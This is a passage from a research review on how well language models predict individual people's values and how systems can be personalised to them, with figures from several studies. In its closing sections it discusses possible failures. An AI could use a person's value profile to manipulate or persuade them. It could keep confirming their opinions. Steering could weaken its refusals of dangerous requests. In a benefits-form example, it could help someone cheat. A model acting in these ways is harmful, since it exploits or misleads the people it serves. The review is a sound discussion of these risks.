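Profiles improved accuracy for five of the seven models, and those five models' predictions were closer to the group centre more than half the time. Bland answers near the middle of every scale could produce a similar pattern, so Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and repeated the count. For all six demographic attributes, the five models' predictions were closer to the centre of people's actual groups more often than expected by chance. Qwen2.5-7B's predictions became less accurate with a profile but were still closer to the centre for 69.4% of people.

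Zhong and colleagues conclude that models gain accuracy by erasing what is distinctive about individuals. The models' answers are less varied than those of real people, which matters if someone uses them to simulate a population. This is weaker evidence that models fail to use information about the individual, because a demographic profile contains nothing else about the person and the best guess will usually be near the centre of the group. A predictor that gave everyone their group's median answers would place practically everyone closer to the centre than their real answers do, yet it might still be the most accurate predictor given that information. The better test is whether a model's predictions stay near the group's centre once it is given a person's own views.

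The results for conversations are hard to interpret for a similar reason. When GPT-5.1 read a conversation, its answers moved away from the group's centre without getting closer to the person's real answers. It was closer to the centre for only 32.4% of people, an apparently large reduction in stereotyping, but its correlation with people's real answers fell to 0.539 for conversations about careers and 0.574 for those about investments, both lower than with no information.

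### Predicting values and sharing them

Much research on unequal treatment measures whose values a model shares, which is different from whose values it can predict. A model could correctly predict that a devout person opposes adoption by gay couples and still answer in favour when asked for its own view. Its own answers could also happen to match those of someone it has no information about.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, studied shared values. They asked ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek questions from the European Social Survey, with no description of any respondent. They took each model's most common answer over 20 attempts and compared it with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The score for one question is

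A = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

so answers of 2 and 4 on a five-point scale give 0.6. Averaged over people and questions, the scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest and Mistral's large model came second, but Wightman and colleagues note that both tend to choose the middle of the scale. The middle of a five-point scale is never more than two steps from anyone's answer, so choosing it guarantees a score of at least 0.6. Claude's higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it shares more of Europeans' values.

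Differences between groups were smaller than differences between models, but they followed a clear pattern. On average, the models' answers were closer to those of people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs. The gap between people who felt most and least comfortable on their household income was 0.039. Muslims had the lowest scores of any demographic group. The widest gap between religious groups, about 0.051, separated Protestants from Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria, the highest and lowest countries, was larger, at 0.090. Men and women differed by less than 0.01.

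Geography also mattered much more than sex in IndieValueCatalog. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to make the countries demographically similar, the standard deviation between countries fell by at most 0.0025 for any model, so the gaps between countries are not due to demographic differences such as some countries having more graduates.

Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in individual people's scores, depending on the model. This was about as much as, or more than, 15 demographic factors explained together. Country and demographics combined explained 27.8% to 42.8%, leaving more than half of the variation unexplained. That supports Jiang and colleagues' view that groups are a poor substitute for individuals.

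The choice of questions greatly affects these figures. On 21 questions about basic personal values, such as how much someone identifies with a person who values tradition or adventure, country explained much less for most of the models. The full set also includes questions about trust in institutions and European unification, and the answers to these probably reflect national politics. The World Values Survey also mixes both kinds of question, so the large gaps between continents may partly come from its political questions.

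Equal accuracy is also an easier goal to defend than equal agreement. When groups disagree, a model that gives everyone the same answer will be closer to some than others, and it can reduce the gap only by changing its answer, often towards the middle. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and homosexuality may explain the lower scores of religious people, because most models decline to answer or support equal rights. A developer who wants a model to support equal rights might accept that gap, but could still want the model to predict a conservative Muslim's views as accurately as a liberal Protestant's.

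A model's own views can affect its predictions. Wang and colleagues ran debates among simulated people about whether to accept newcomers, and included the unmodified model as a participant. The model was consistently the most welcoming. Simulated people based on lists of value statements were also uniformly welcoming, while those based on written profiles disagreed more, and the simulated native-born American and Russian remained sceptical throughout. Each debate had only eight simulated people, so this is limited evidence. But if models tend to rely on their own views when they are unsure about a person, their predictions will be more accurate for people who share those views.

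## Training on the survey answers, and the step to alignment

None of the ten models tested in 2024 beat a majority vote, but none had been trained for the task. Jiang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a model on the answers of people outside the test group and called the resulting models IndieValueReasoners. They wanted to find patterns in people's values and see how predictable the answers are, not to build a finished system.

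### How the training worked

Every IndieValueReasoner starts as Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models in the 2024 tests. Each training example contains one person's demonstration statements and the options for one other question, and the model learns to answer with the option that person chose. Jiang and colleagues created up to 1,600 examples for each of the 253 questions, about 405,000 in all, and trained the model on the full set twice.

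A model trained with 50 demonstration statements in every example did well when given 50 but made poor use of more, and one trained with 200 in every example did poorly with fewer. The best model was trained with a random number between 50 and 200 in half of its examples and the full 200 in the other half. Its training was also split equally between polar and refined options.

Jiang and colleagues compared the trained models with a nearest-neighbour baseline, which uses no language model. For each test person, the baseline finds the 24 other respondents who share the most demonstration statements with them, then predicts the most common answer among those 24.

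| Predictor | Polar (%) | Refined (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 54.3 | 38.0 | 46.2 |
| Majority vote | 65.0 | 48.7 | 56.8 |
| 24 nearest neighbours among 1,600 people | 70.4 | 54.4 | 62.4 |
| Single nearest neighbour among everyone | 69.8 | 53.5 | 61.7 |
| 24 nearest neighbours among everyone | 73.7 | 59.5 | 66.6 |
| Llama trained on polar options only | 73.6 | 44.1 | 58.8 |
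| Llama trained on refined options only | 73.3 | 59.9 | 66.6 |
| Best trained Llama | 74.7 | 60.6 | 67.7 |

The researchers chose 24 neighbours because that number scored best on the test people, which inflates the baseline's score. The effect is tiny, since any number from 17 to 35 gives a combined score between 66.4% and 66.6%.

### Where the gain comes from

Training raised Llama's combined accuracy by 21.5 points, and about half of that gain brought it level with the majority vote. The training data included none of the test people, but it did include every probe question, with answers from up to 1,600 other people, so the model could learn which answers are common.

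The other half, 10.8 points, must come mostly from the person's own statements, because a predictor that gives everyone the same answer can't do much better than the majority vote. This is the clearest evidence in the study that a person's known answers help to predict the rest. But the nearest-neighbour baseline achieves 9.8 of those 10.8 points by counting shared answers, so the language model adds only 1 point. The model might have an advantage on questions nobody in the survey has answered, because it can read the question itself. Jiang and colleagues did not test this, which would have required leaving some questions out of training.

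Training also improved the model's predictions of how strongly people hold their views. The rough calculation that gave 56% for GPT-4o and 75% for the majority vote gives about 81% for the trained model. The model trained only on polar options did worse than the majority vote on refined options, so training on polar options alone had not taught it to predict strength.

Some of the improvement may come from reversing a side effect of standard chatbot training. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that common methods for teaching models to follow instructions make them worse at adopting different people's judgements. The starting Llama model had already gone through such training.

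### How many people the model learned from

When the baseline draws neighbours from a random pool of 1,600 people, it scores 62.4%, five points below the best trained model. Jiang and colleagues say their model also used only 1,600 people per question, and conclude that language models can learn value patterns from much less data.

The phrase "per question" matters here, because they appear to have drawn new people for each of the 253 questions. In that case, the chance that any one of the 92,479 available people never appears in the training data is

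(1 − 1,600 / 92,479)²⁵³ ≈ 0.012

so the model would have learned from about 99% of them. If each person instead supplied four of a question's examples, one for each combination of format and statement count, the share would still be about two thirds.

The model does look efficient if one counts answers instead of people. Both methods had at most 1,600 people's answers to any one probe question, and the model made better use of them. But the model could also learn which opinions tend to go together from tens of thousands of other people, while the baseline had only its 1,600. Training a model on a fixed group of 1,600 people would give a fair comparison.

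### Demographics after training

Jiang and colleagues also trained a model on demographic descriptions alone, such as "I'm 25-34 years old". It reached 67.4% on the polar questions when given a new person's demographics. A model trained on the same number of examples made from value statements reached 73.5% when given value statements. The demographic model beat the majority vote by about 2.5 points, and the value-statement model beat it by about 8.5. This is better evidence for modelling individuals than the tests of GPT-4o, because each model was trained on the kind of information it received in the test.

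Neither model could use the kind of information it wasn't trained on. The one trained on demographics scored 63.8% when given value statements, and the one trained on value statements scored about 62.8% when given demographics. Both scores are below the majority vote. A model trained on a mixture of the two scored 73.7% on value statements and about 68.0% on demographics.

### Whose answers became easier to predict

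The Value Inequity Index fell from 2.97 for untrained Llama to 2.22 for the best trained model. Accuracy rose by 18.2 points in South America, previously the worst-predicted continent, compared with 14.4 in North America and 12.5 in Oceania. The standard deviation across continents fell from 5.55 to 3.31, and across income groups from 4.05 to 2.83.

The Value Inequity Index for citizenship rose instead, from 2.44 to 3.51. The index is a standard deviation, which for two groups is half the difference between them, so the gap between citizens and non-citizens grew from 4.9 to 7.0 points. The 800 people in the test set probably include few non-citizens, so chance could explain much of the change.

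After training, the small Llama was still less even across groups than the untrained Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 1.94 on the index. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from predicting individuals better. The small Llama may have predicted typical answers poorly in some regions before training, and learning the common answers would fix that. Jiang and colleagues do not report the index for the majority vote, which would help to separate these explanations.

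Jiang and colleagues also trained six models, each on survey answers from a single continent. The models for Europe, North America and Asia were the best of the six at predicting people from their own continent, and those for South America and Africa came second on theirs. The North American model did best on South Americans, and the European model did best on Africans. They attribute this to geographical closeness and influence between the continents. The North American model's result may have a simpler explanation, because Mexico, Guatemala and Nicaragua also took part in the survey and would normally count as North America.

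The Oceania model did poorly everywhere except in Oceania and North America, probably because all its training data came from New Zealand, where answers vary less. A model trained on people from all continents matched or beat the single-continent models on every continent.

### From predicting values to acting on them

Even a perfect prediction of a person's values would not determine how an AI system should act. In one training example, a person thinks it justifiable to claim government benefits without being entitled to them. If this person asked an AI system for help with a benefits form, the system could help them cheat or help them fill in the form honestly, and the prediction about their values would be equally correct either way.

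Jiang and colleagues suggest that a good model of each person's values could help mental-health chatbots offer more fitting support and recommendation systems make more relevant suggestions. They acknowledge that turning such a model into behaviour is hard, partly because preferences change with time and context.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) make a similar case in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*. Developers typically align a model with feedback from fewer than 100 people, and hundreds of millions of users get the same defaults. Adapting the model to each user could make it more useful, respect a wider range of beliefs and give people more control over it. But Kirk and colleagues do not assume that people would approve of the result on reflection, especially if the system infers preferences from their behaviour instead of asking them.

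Researchers have since built systems that act on a person's values. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams et al., 2026) uses the World Values Survey answers of 5,652 people in Britain and the United States, and converts them into statements as IndieValueCatalog does. A small value model compresses each person's answers into 32 numbers. A second network turns these into a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3-8B, to shift its output. The language model itself stays unchanged.

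The value model alone predicted 78.9% of people's hidden answers, compared with 72.7% when it had no information about the person. The steered Llama was right only 64.9% of the time, 1.6 points more than when the researchers steered it towards the average person. Most of what the value model had learned about people therefore did not carry over to Llama's answers. Steering it towards the individual helped more on the 27% of answers that went against the majority, where accuracy rose by 6.4 points to 40.7%, with almost no loss on the others.

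Choosing an answer for someone is still prediction. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, came closer to ordinary use by adapting advice. They had a language model write 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict, and used the questionnaire results of 152 Americans, scored on 19 basic values such as tradition and achievement. For each value, their system calculates

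s = u × r

where u is the value's importance to the person, relative to their other values, and r is its relevance to the dilemma (0, 0.5 or 1). The two values with the highest scores then guide the advice.

An automated rater scored how strongly each piece of advice expressed the relevant values, and the researchers correlated these scores with the person's own priorities. The correlation was 0.13 both for unadapted advice and for advice adapted to demographics. It was 0.29 when the model received the person's full profile, 0.37 when it received only the selected values, and 0.52 when it had also been trained on examples of each value. As with the long lists of survey answers, selecting the relevant information worked better than supplying all of it.

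Human readers noticed the adaptation much less, rating the selected values at 4.62 out of 6 in advice from the prompting method that scored 0.37 and 4.44 in unadapted advice. According to human raters, the method with the highest correlation also lowered the logical quality of the advice from 4.10 to 3.88 out of 5. Advice that favoured power, status or achievement was the hardest to produce, perhaps because developers train models to be caring and cautious. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not test whether the people whose profiles they used would have found the adapted advice better.

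Advice can also go wrong if changing its values changes its facts. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *VISA* by leaving the original model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its answers. They rewarded the second model separately for matching a target set of values and for staying consistent with the original text. It scored 0.87 for consistency and 0.71 for similarity to the target values. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched the values slightly better, at 0.75 to 0.76, but with detailed instructions its consistency fell to 0.49.

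### Profiles that people can read and change

People can't easily interpret thirty-two numbers or a steering vector that describes them. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short description in plain language instead. One language model reads some of a person's judgements and writes a value profile, with phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language". Another model reads only the profile and predicts the person's other judgements. The researchers trained only the second model, so that the profiles would stay readable and not turn into a code.

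They tested the method on six datasets covering political opinions, hate speech, toxic language, moral judgements and preferences between chatbot answers. To measure how much a profile reveals, they compared the second model's prediction error with and without it:

information in profile = error without profile − error with profile

Here error is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the person's actual answer. On the four largest datasets, profiles kept more than 70% of the information in the original judgements. However, one of the four had no human raters, and the researchers instead treated each written value, right or duty in it as a separate rater.

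Profiles were more informative than demographics on four of the five datasets that included demographics. The exception was the American opinion survey, where political affiliation was highly predictive. This survey was the dataset most like the World Values Survey, and sorting its respondents into eight shared profiles worked about as well as giving each person their own. Much of a profile's benefit may therefore come from grouping people better than the usual demographics do, at least for political opinions in one country.

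A person could correct a profile that misrepresented them, and the correction should change the system's behaviour predictably. Sorensen and colleagues tested this by asking Gemini to match two profiles to the two sets of predictions they produced. Gemini was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, against 50% by chance. They used the pairs of profiles whose predictions differed most, so small edits may have less obvious effects. They did not ask people to edit their profiles or say whether they felt well represented.

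*AI and My Values* (2026) offers some evidence on how well people recognize themselves in such descriptions. Participants rated AI personas that answered questions on their behalf. On personal questions, a persona made from their own chats averaged 4.83 and one made from 19 survey scores averaged 4.62, compared with 2.27 for a persona designed to be their opposite. Participants often found the survey persona vague, even though it scored nearly as well as the chat persona.

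### Risks and safeguards

A profile of someone's values can reveal their religion, their politics and their views on sexuality. Kirk and colleagues warn that systems that infer such things from conversations make privacy violations and unwanted profiling more likely. Such a system may not need much information, since Xu and colleagues found that about eight well-chosen questions provided 94% of the improvement available from a person's full set of answers. Needing so few answers would spare users a long questionnaire, but it would also make it easier to profile people who never agreed to answer one.

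The same information about a person's values could help someone manipulate them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh expect advice that fits a person's values to be more persuasive, whether the aim is to help that person or to sell them something. They see no way to remove this risk from the method itself, so they want systems to tell users when a response is tailored to their values, and to use a profile only with consent that users can withdraw.

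Some harms could arise even if nobody intends them. Kirk and colleagues point out that a more useful system is easier to depend on too much, and that a system that keeps confirming a person's opinions may distort their picture of the world. If this happened to many people, it could deepen political divisions. Steering might also weaken a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

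Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues proposed three layers of control in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), an earlier version of their work. Governments or international bodies would set limits that nobody could switch off, companies could add their own restrictions and requirements, and users could adapt the system within those bounds. A legal ban on assisting fraud would settle the benefits example whatever the user's values. The arrangement would settle fewer of the questions on which the survey's respondents disagree most, such as religion or homosexuality, because a government that sets the outer limits could also use them to impose its own views.
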